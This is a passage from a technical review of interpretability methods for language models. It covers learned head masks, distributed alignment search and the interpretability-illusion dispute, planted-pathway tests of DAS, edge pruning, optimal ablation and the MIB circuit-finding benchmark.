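| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% → 62.6% | 23.8% → 80.7% | 18 of 32 | 8 |

The patches had large effects in both directions, and the two masks overlap far more than chance would predict. But each contains 14 to 16 heads that the other lacks, so "the gate heads" are two sets. Some difference is expected, because copying activations into an altered run and into an unaltered one can reveal different components. Zou and colleagues also trained the masks differently. For the gate-on mask only, they forced certain later heads to attend to the right place, so that the mask would not select heads for choosing the position.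 Chance may also explain some of the difference, and retraining each mask from new starting values would show how much.

Zou and colleagues chose 32 heads because it was the smallest size they tried at which trained masks clearly beat random sets from the same layers, in both directions and in all three models. The advantage appeared only between 16 and 32 heads, which suggests that many heads share this function. By contrast, patching one head at a time was enough to find the one or two later heads in each model that most influence which position it reports, so a learned mask may not be necessary when a few heads produce most of an effect.

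### Rounding and missed solutions

A mask with intermediate values describes a model in which some components are partly patched, and rounding those values to 0 or 1 changes that model. Davies and colleagues report that rounding typically made little difference, which fits their choice of penalty. In their LSTM study, De Cao and colleagues rounded at 0.5 and added a second penalty on values between 0 and 1 to keep the change small. Voita and colleagues found that their gates ended up almost fully open or closed without such a penalty. Zou's masks need no rounding because every training run uses a yes-or-no choice. Rounding could still matter in a new experiment, but measuring the effect again with the rounded mask is an easy way to check.

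Missed solutions are harder to detect. Gradient descent can settle on a set that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. The DiffMask paper reports a rare direct test, using a small sentiment classifier and sentences short enough for an exhaustive search to find the smallest set of words that preserved the prediction. De Cao and colleagues trained a separate mask for each sentence, instead of using the classifier that normally predicts masks, and compared the results with those from the search.

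The learned masks were optimal for 32.67% of sentences, against 8.83% for REINFORCE. They were often close, with an F1 score of 80.75 for individual words, a measure that penalizes both choosing wrong words and missing right ones. These masks covered input words in a small model, so the exact rates may not carry over to attention heads. But finding a mask over thousands of components requires a much larger search, with no exhaustive answer to check the result against. The fact that training stopped at a particular set is therefore not enough to show that the set is the smallest possible.

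### Different runs, different sets

Even a perfect search can't single out one set when several are equally good. Chen and colleagues saw this with redundant connections in masks trained by noising, and De Cao's LSTM results show similar variation among single units. For pronouns, when replacement was limited to the subject, three units appeared in all ten runs and seven others appeared in 10% to 60% of runs.

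De Cao and colleagues also trained five new LSTMs from different starting weights. On average, their method flipped 88.7% of verb predictions using 4.7 units, with little variation between models. They therefore call the method robust. The results support this for its success rate and the number of units it needs, but they don't show whether repeated runs on one model would choose the same units.

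Nam and colleagues measured this instability in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to improve the model's predictions on a dataset. A gate may be open because the head is needed or because there is no reason to close it. To separate these cases, they trained the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure to close and once with slight pressure to open. A head counts as facilitating if its gate stays open under pressure to close, interfering if its gate stays closed under pressure to open, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure both times.

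They repeated this with ten random seeds for each model and task. The ranges cover the four models:

| Task | Facilitating heads, on average | In at least one of ten runs | In all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 67.9–72.8% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 56.6–75.4% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 74.4–81.1% | 18.3–38.3% |

If every run had found the same heads, the three figures in each row would be equal. If each syntax run had picked 25.6% of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would have appeared in at least one run and almost none in every run. The syntax results are much closer to random selection than to full agreement. Selection was more stable for mathematics, probably because the task needs more of the heads. Across all tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one run.

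Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads, with little overlap, each sufficient for the task. Their tests support this: disabling the heads that a run marked as facilitating lowered performance in that run's gated model. But closing a gate is a form of zero ablation, which can disturb later layers in unnatural ways. Some of the variation may come from how the remaining heads respond to that disturbance rather than from alternative routes the model uses on ordinary text.

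This instability affects how researchers should compare masks with patching. Nam and colleagues tested whether heads found by activation patching also counted as facilitating. They trained 10 or 20 sets of gates for each task and took each head's highest score. The heads found by patching scored significantly higher than the rest. A single set of gates could have marked some of them as irrelevant only because another head had taken their place.

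A component that the mask selects in every run is probably hard to replace. One that it selects in only a few runs may be a substitute for another component or may have been selected by chance. To tell which, researchers can disable the components selected in one run and test whether those selected in another can still produce the behaviour.

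## How are directions inside a component learned, and does the model use them?

The masks described so far patch whole heads, neurons or layers. But a network can spread one variable over many neurons and store several variables in the same neurons. To change just one variable, a researcher has to swap a single direction in the activation, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers, and leave the rest in place.

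Suppose two neurons jointly store two variables, A and B. Neuron 1 outputs (A + B)/√2 and neuron 2 outputs (A − B)/√2. In the base run A is 0 and B is 1, and in the source run A is 1 and B is 0. The researcher wants to change A and keep B.

| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Source | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 patched | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
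| Neuron 2 patched | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| A patched after a rotation | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching neuron 1 has no effect because its value is the same in both runs. Patching neuron 2 changes both variables, so no choice of whole neurons changes A alone. If the researcher instead treats the two outputs as a point on a plane and rotates it by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are B and A. Copying A from the source run and rotating back gives 1.41 and 0, which is what the neurons output when both variables are 1.

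### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation by gradient descent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) to fix two problems with earlier interchange interventions, including their own. Those interventions needed a brute-force search for where a network stores a variable, and they assumed that each variable has its own separate set of neurons.

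The researcher states a causal model of the task, chooses a location in the network, and decides how many coordinates, k, each variable gets. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and take the activation at the chosen location from each.
2. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R to express them in new coordinates.
3. Replace the k coordinates assigned to the variable in the base activation with those from the source.
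4. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the causal model's answer when its variable takes the source value. Adjust R to bring the two closer, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is:

new activation = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

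Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It rotates its input (p, q) by 20 degrees to get two hidden values and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. If only q is true in the base input and both are true in the source input, copying the value of p from source to base should change the answer to "true". Copying the first hidden value raises the sum only to 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the hidden values 20 degrees in the opposite direction recovers p and q. Copying p there and rotating back raises the sum to 1.88, so the answer changes to "true".

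### A perfect score with two explanations

In their first real test, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. It had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. People might solve this by checking each pair and then comparing the results. When the network had 16 neurons per layer and DAS used eight coordinates for each check, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached 60%, compared with about 50% for chance. These figures somewhat overstate how well DAS performs, because they are the best of three runs and come from the training data.

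The second test used a BERT model trained on the inference task from Geiger's 2020 work, where the answer depends on the relation between two words and on whether the sentence contains "not". DAS again reached 100%, with 256 of the 768 coordinates in layer 9 assigned to each variable. The paper prints the same nine brute-force scores for both experiments, probably a copying error, so it is unclear how far DAS beat brute force here.

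The two perfect scores turned out to have different explanations when the researchers learned a second rotation inside the coordinates they had already found, to test whether these could be split further. In BERT, the coordinates thought to encode the relation between the two words split almost perfectly into the identities of the words, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. In the object network, a similar split scored about 51%. BERT's coordinates therefore seem to hold the two words, from which later layers can work out the relation, while the object network stores the result of the comparison itself. An IIA of 100% doesn't distinguish between these cases, because swapping both words also changes their relation.

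### Learning how many directions to swap

DAS leaves the researcher to choose k. An activation with 1,024 numbers would in principle need 1,024 separate training runs to try every size. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search with Boundless DAS, which learns where each variable's block of coordinates begins and ends. The mask value for coordinate i is:

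mask = sigmoid((i − start) / β) × sigmoid((end − i) / β)

Suppose a block covers coordinates 0 to 100. With β = 10, coordinate 90 has a mask value of 0.73 and coordinate 110 has 0.27, so both are partly swapped. With β = 1, the values are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training lowers β gradually, so the boundaries are soft enough at first for gradient descent to move them and are sharp by the end. A single block is enough because the rotation can place any direction inside it.

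Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt asks the model to say yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They tested four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's correct answers alone could not distinguish between them.

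| Proposed causal model | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA after training |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then the upper limit at the end | about 50% | 90% |
| Check each limit separately, then combine the results | about 50% | 86% |
| Find the midpoint and measure the distance from it | about 60% | 70% |
| Store the two limits together as one interval | about 60% | 72% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the two limits. The models that include these checks score high, though each score is the maximum over many layers and tokens and the best of three runs. The alternatives' low scores are weaker evidence against them. As the researchers acknowledge, a rotation can miss a variable that the network encodes in a highly non-linear way, and the midpoint and the interval are more complicated quantities than a true-or-false check.

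The transfer tests are more convincing than the original scores. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 94%, and 95% when tested with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Adding an irrelevant sentence before the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", gave 83%, close to Alpaca's own accuracy of 84% on those prompts. Each variable took up 5% to 10% of the activation, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. A true-or-false value could fit in one dimension, so these dimensions may well carry other information too.

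Wu and colleagues also trained Boundless DAS on a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. IIA reached 69%, but always giving the more common answer would score 66%. On every transfer test, IIA fell to 0%. They also found directions in the random model that pushed its output towards "dog" and "give". A large enough network contains some directions that fit a training target by chance, and testing on changed prompts is a good way to detect them.

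Researchers still use these methods. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns the rotation and the number of coordinates together, using a mask that sharpens during training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) fixes the number of coordinates, k, and learns only k columns of the rotation matrix. This leaves far fewer entries to learn, since a full rotation of Alpaca's activations has 16.8 million and each column has 4,096.

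One can also compute the directions beforehand and learn only which of them to swap. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did this in 2025 to study how language models track characters' beliefs, learning a mask over singular vectors from 80 examples. The singular vectors of a set of activations are perpendicular directions, ordered by how widely the activations spread along them. The mask needs only one number per direction, which helps when examples are scarce. But a variable's direction may combine several singular vectors, and then no selection of them isolates it.

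### A direction the network does not use

DAS looks for any direction whose swap produces the right output, and the network may not use that direction in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. (The published version has a minus sign on the second unit, which changes nothing important.)

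Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second can affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The table shows the results of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| What is patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
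| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last row shows exactly the output a researcher would hope for. The mixed direction has different values in the two runs because of the first unit, and the swap spreads that difference over both units. This sets the second unit to 2, a value it never has on any input, and the output rises by 4. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the successful patch suggests that the first two units carry x to the output.

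They expect the same thing to happen often inside MLPs because, as in their account of ROME edits, the output matrix discards activity that differs between prompts. In GPT-2 small, it discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of neuron activity. The MLP can also write in almost any direction, including ones that later components respond to. An MLP that plays no part in a task can therefore supply both the disconnected and the dormant directions, if the residual stream carries the information past it.

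To test this, Makelov and colleagues returned to the name-completion task. They used DAS to learn one direction carrying the S-inhibition heads' signal about the repeated name's position, once in the neurons of MLP 8 and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect later computation. For the MLP, this is the part its output matrix maps to zero, and for the residual stream, the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries.

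| What is patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name, on average. Patching one direction in the MLP had a sizeable effect, though patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the original answer. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that can't influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without such a part, and further experiments showed that the S-inhibition heads write to it.

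They also trained DAS on the neurons of an MLP with random weights in the same position, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more. The random MLP can't have learned anything about names, so finding a direction with this effect in the trained MLP is no evidence that the trained MLP helps with the task.

A similar experiment in GPT-2 XL learned a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts. Patching along these directions changed the recalled fact, but patching all of the MLP's neurons had little effect. Makelov and colleagues still recommend DAS, but in the residual stream, where no other route can carry the information around the patch. They also recommend checking each direction by more than its effect on the output.

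### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for these directions. They regard the directions as discoveries about distributed representations, and argue that the test for illusions can classify a direction as illusory even when everyone considers it genuine.

Their example is the third unit of the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the effective part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By Makelov's criterion, this unit would count as an illusion even though it carries the signal.

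This calculation depends on the length of the vector. The effective part has a length of only 0.45, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov's code does rescale the vector, and write that this would make the apparent illusion larger. Working through the example gives the opposite result:

| Direction | Rise in output, full direction | Effective part, not rescaled | Effective part, rescaled |
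|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit (genuine) | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Mix of first and second units (disputed) | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |

The genuine direction looks worse than the disputed one without rescaling, but both pass with it. The toy network has only one output, so the directions' effective parts differ only in length, and the test can't distinguish them. The example is therefore poor evidence about how the test performs in GPT-2, where an MLP has 768 outputs.

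The broader geometric argument doesn't depend on this example. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and these can overlap with directions that later layers ignore. A genuine representation can therefore have a part that later layers ignore, and so can an ordinary patch of a whole neuron. Finding such a part isn't enough to show that a direction is misleading.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a network can have several correct descriptions. If the disputed direction is used as one of the toy network's coordinates, the same computation can be written as x − x + x. The first and last terms are both copies of the input, and swapping either changes the output correctly. But in an ordinary run the first two terms always cancel, so the first term, the disputed copy, affects the output only when an experimenter changes it without changing the second.

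They also find the evidence from GPT-2 unconvincing. The direction in MLP 8 flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they count this as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, if the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

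That example doesn't fit the experiment well, because GPT-2's logit difference there starts at about 3.3, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues also point out that four heads write the position signal, so changing one component may be too weak to flip an answer. Wu and colleagues' own results in their reply support this point. They trained DAS on each layer 8 head separately and found an IIA of 0% every time, including for the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Those two heads together scored less than 20%. An IIA near zero therefore doesn't show that a component carries nothing relevant, because the S-inhibition heads do carry relevant information. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many heads.

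The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always produced the source's answer would pass this test but probably wouldn't work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on new ones. Makelov and colleagues agree that the illusion is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. But their name-completion experiment tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

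The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name-completion experiment and found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They traced most of the position signal to the attention heads in layer 8, where the IIA rose from about 11% in the incoming residual stream to 69% in the outgoing one. Geiger, who helped invent DAS and write the reply, also co-authored the published version of Makelov's paper.

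The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation should cover. Wu and colleagues consider a causal model correct if the network responds to a stated set of interventions as the model predicts. Makelov and colleagues want to know which pathway the network uses when nobody intervenes. For that purpose their concern is justified, since even an MLP with random weights can provide a direction that works when patched.

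### Unnatural activations and unrestricted maps

A dormant pathway becomes active only when a patch creates activations that ordinary prompts don't. Grant and colleagues measured how far patched activations are from natural ones, using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. They tested three methods: Boundless DAS on the price task, patching with the average difference between two conditions, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few features. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. They also proved that swapping coordinates will eventually produce an unnatural point unless the natural activations fill every combination of their coordinate values. A convex region meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

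Grant and colleagues also construct a case where a patch activates what they call a hidden pathway. A small network scores inputs as class A or class B, and one of its units is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input changes the answer to A, as intended, but the entire positive score comes from the normally inactive unit. A patch can also look harmless on every prompt tested and change the answer in some other context. Such departures from the network's normal behavior may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but they could invalidate an account of how the network normally works.

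The learned map can also be too flexible. DAS uses a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible function, which *Parasite Features* (2026) calls an alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. Such a map can act like a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the map can label each one with whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. It can then send each swapped combination of labels to an activation that happens to give the right output. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, we learn nothing about the network from the match.

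The proof doesn't make DAS meaningless, because a rotation can't rearrange activations so freely. But it means the evidence from DAS rests partly on the assumption that networks store variables along straight directions. If a researcher drops that assumption to find variables stored in other ways, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map may become. Restricting the map to rotations doesn't completely remove the problem either. When Geiger's group tried DAS on random networks, DAS failed in small ones, but the IIA rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

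### Planting hidden pathways

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen addressed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input of a later MLP, but its threshold is just above the highest value found on any test prompt, so it stays inactive on those prompts and doesn't change the model's answers. When a patch succeeds, switching off the planted units shows how much of the result depended on them.

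Three kinds of pathway were visible in single units: new units that are normally silent, extra input to one existing neuron, and extra input spread over 64 neurons. The fourth kind spread its input over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen trained DAS on these models for two tasks, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The table shows the share of successful DAS patches in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer.

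| Model | Pronouns, visible pathways | Pronouns, in-range pathways | Agreement, visible pathways | Agreement, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 16.5% | 0.2–7% | 6.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 15.9% | 17–26% | 17.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 5.7% | 46–47% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 24.9% | 47–76% | 38.2% |

On the pronoun task, DAS clearly relied more on the visible shortcuts than on the model's own mechanism. It relied on them less for agreement, especially in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong. These percentages show that DAS has no built-in bias towards the natural mechanism. They don't estimate how often DAS goes wrong in practice, because Liu and Chen built the pathways to be easy to trigger and designed half of the units to push towards the expected answer.

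Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect successes that depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, these successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones were, by two common distance measures. Activity in later layers was more informative. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in those layers cut the share of pronoun successes that ran mainly through visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples. But when DAS could not use the directions that carry the genuine signal, 92% to 100% of its remaining successes relied on planted pathways, even with the penalty.

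Liu and Chen built a detector to look for hidden pathways in unmodified models. It reruns a successful patch while holding each later MLP neuron within the range seen in natural runs that gave the same answer. It flags the patch if the model's preference for that answer falls by more than the preference's typical size on an ordinary prompt. The detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful patches from DAS and other standard methods in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

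The exception came from a restricted version of DAS, which could not use the main directions of variation in the activations or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. On the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, the detector flagged 49 of 154 successes with one main direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded, or about 30% in both cases. All the flagged cases came from patches at the final token, where full patches produced none and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. The flagged patches pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range rather than activating normally inactive ones. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may react to the detector's own changes, making a patch look more dependent on unusual activity than it is. In the same test on Pythia-6.9B with one direction excluded, the detector flagged none of the 2,232 successes across three tasks.

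Most of these results are reassuring only about pathways the detector can detect. On models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved visible units, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed within its natural range. A version that also checks for unusual combinations did better on some models, but was no better than chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. Both versions examine only MLP neurons at the final token, so they can miss pathways that run through attention or other tokens.

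The tests also patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer problems. The low rates in unmodified models therefore support their advice to use DAS there, but are only weak evidence about directions learned among the neurons inside an MLP, where they found the illusion. Measuring how common the illusion is inside MLPs would require a similar test on patches there, with a detector that can recognise unusual combinations of ordinary values.

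## Do learned methods find better circuits than patching?

Learned masks have found smaller and more faithful circuits than ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, and than plain edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a gradient. They have not clearly beaten the best gradient estimates, and in GPT-2 small, exact patching does about as well as any of these methods. The ranking changes with the model, circuit size and scoring metric.

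### Masks on connections

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) trained a mask over the connections between components instead of over the components. They wanted an alternative to ACDC, whose search is too slow for large datasets or models with billions of parameters, and to attribution patching, which is often inaccurate and scores each edge without considering which other edges are present.

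Edge pruning gives each edge from a sender j to a receiver i a mask value z. Here 1 keeps the edge and 0 replaces its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, the reverse of the convention used for masks so far:

input to i = sum over all senders j of [z × output of j + (1 − z) × corrupted output of j]

An ordinary transformer can't give each component its own mixture of earlier outputs, because the residual stream holds only their running sum. Edge pruning therefore stores each output separately and computes a mixture for each receiving component, which takes more memory.

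Training uses Hard Concrete masks and minimises the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target t for the share of edges removed, rather than fixing the strength of the sparsity penalty. If the current share is s, the penalty is λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², and training raises λ₁ and λ₂ while s is below t. Training with edge masks alone tended to leave too many edges, so they added a second mask over senders, which can remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

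They compared the three methods on GPT-2 small, using held-out prompts for testing. On a pronoun task and a single-template version of name completion, edge pruning was slightly better, and only for small circuits. Its advantage was much larger on year completion and on name completion with 30 templates. The table shows results for the 30-template task, with about 3.4% of edges kept and one H100 graphics processor.

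| Method | KL divergence, 200 training prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 training prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so at this size only edge pruning found a useful circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues report that edge pruning's circuit was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times as many edges. ACDC circuits of about that size were probably worse than guessing, which makes the match less impressive.

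Edge pruning took nearly the same time on both datasets because it ran for the same number of training steps on each. It processed about 96,000 of the 100,000 prompts once each, and would have had to go over the 200 prompts hundreds of times. With the small dataset, attribution patching was about 130 times faster than edge pruning. The comparison left out EAP-IG, a more faithful version of attribution patching that averages gradients over blended prompts.

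Edge pruning exactly recovered the known circuits in two tiny transformers compiled from programs. The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues tried it on was CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges and required 32 H100 processors. The model's task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False", given either an instruction or three worked examples.

| Edges kept | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
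|---|---|---|
| All 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| 1,041, trained with the instruction | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| 1,464, trained with examples | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| The 653 shared by both circuits | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so the model very likely uses some of the same mechanism for both prompts. The instruction circuit's accuracy is within 3 points of the model's, but it gives a different answer from the model on 10% of the questions. Nobody ran ACDC or attribution patching on this model for comparison. The researchers interpreted only a small part of the circuit, which has a thousand edges and is still hard to understand.

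### Learning the replacement value

Edge pruning learns which edges to replace but takes the replacement values from a corrupted prompt. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson used to find the least damaging constant for a single component, fits those values as well. In a circuit, each component gets one constant vector, shared by all its removed edges. ACDC and attribution patching can't use these constants directly, because the best constants depend on which edges the circuit keeps and would have to be refit for every candidate circuit. Training a mask can fit the edges and constants together.

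Li and Janson also introduced uniform gradient sampling, a way to train the mask. Each edge has a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. In each run, the edge's mask value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and is otherwise exactly 0 or 1. At θ = 0.5, a quarter of the draws are intermediate, but at θ = 0.95 fewer than 5% are. Training takes gradients only from the intermediate draws, so it concentrates on the edges whose membership in the circuit is least certain.

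In GPT-2 small, this method beat ACDC, attribution patching and a Hard Concrete mask over edges at every circuit size on name completion and year completion. Using replacement values from corrupted prompts, it found a 385-edge circuit for name completion with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges.

Fitting the constants improved the circuits further. At 1,000 edges, divergence was 32% lower than with values from a matched corrupted prompt, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with values from random prompts. Fitted constants also narrowed the gap between learned circuits and the hand-made circuit of Wang and colleagues. Under the other kinds of replacement, learned circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% lower divergence than the hand-made circuit. With fitted constants, the best circuit of the same size had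 only 29% lower divergence.

Li and Janson conclude that the hand-made circuit looked poor mainly because the replaced components were passing false information to the rest of the model. That is plausible, but the constants could also be making up for missing parts of the circuit. A constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about which name is repeated, but it can shift later components into a range where an incomplete circuit works better. Training favors constants that do this.

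They used the same idea to revise causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, they replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a fitted vector instead of adding noise. This removed more information about the subject. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%, whereas noise lowered it to 12.3%. The table gives the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five adjacent attention layers at the last token.

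| Attention layers restored | After noise | After the fitted vector |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, on average | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the fitted vector, attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% on their own, so a ten-layer window was not always necessary. The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson fitted a separate vector for each tested activation to make restoring it as effective as possible. That fitting can't explain why the middle layers scored lower than with noise, so the lower scores are better evidence that these traces are more precise. Most of the differences they describe are in attention layers, so they provide little evidence about whether recall is concentrated in the middle MLPs.

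### A common benchmark

Each of the two papers used its own prompts and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same models and data. The benchmark has four tasks: name completion, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). GPT-2 is used only for name completion because it can't do the other tasks. A fifth model was trained to contain a known circuit for name completion.

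The benchmark measures the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to its corrupted version, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every edge replaced. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it has the same logit difference as the model. Mueller and colleagues calculate this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and plot f against circuit size. They take two scores from the curve:

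- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards finding components that help with the task.
- CMD (circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, so it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

If f is 1 at every size, CPR is about 1 and CMD is 0. If f stays at 0 until the circuit includes half the edges and then rises evenly to 1, CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. Random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75.

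The table gives CMD for the three combinations on which Mueller and colleagues could run every method. The last column is for the model with the known circuit and gives the chance that a method ranks a random edge inside the circuit above a random edge outside it.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, colours | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
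| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

In GPT-2, the methods perform almost equally well. In Qwen, exact patching does much worse than the methods that estimate it, and the learned mask matches the best of those estimates on names but not on colours. Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first overall, but plain attribution patching had the best CMD on the harder science questions in Llama, 0.18 against 0.22.

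The benchmark has no exact patching results for Gemma or Llama because patching takes too long in models of that size. It also has no learned mask results for them because the method ran out of memory. For larger models, the benchmark therefore compares gradient estimates only with one another and with a few weaker methods.

Mueller and colleagues' comparison is not a fair test of optimal ablation either. They fitted the constants beforehand and combined them with attribution patching, instead of learning them along with a mask. They then judged every circuit by inserting activations from corrupted prompts. As they expected, attribution patching did far better in GPT-2 when it also used activations from corrupted prompts (0.03, where lower is better) than when it used fitted constants (0.30).

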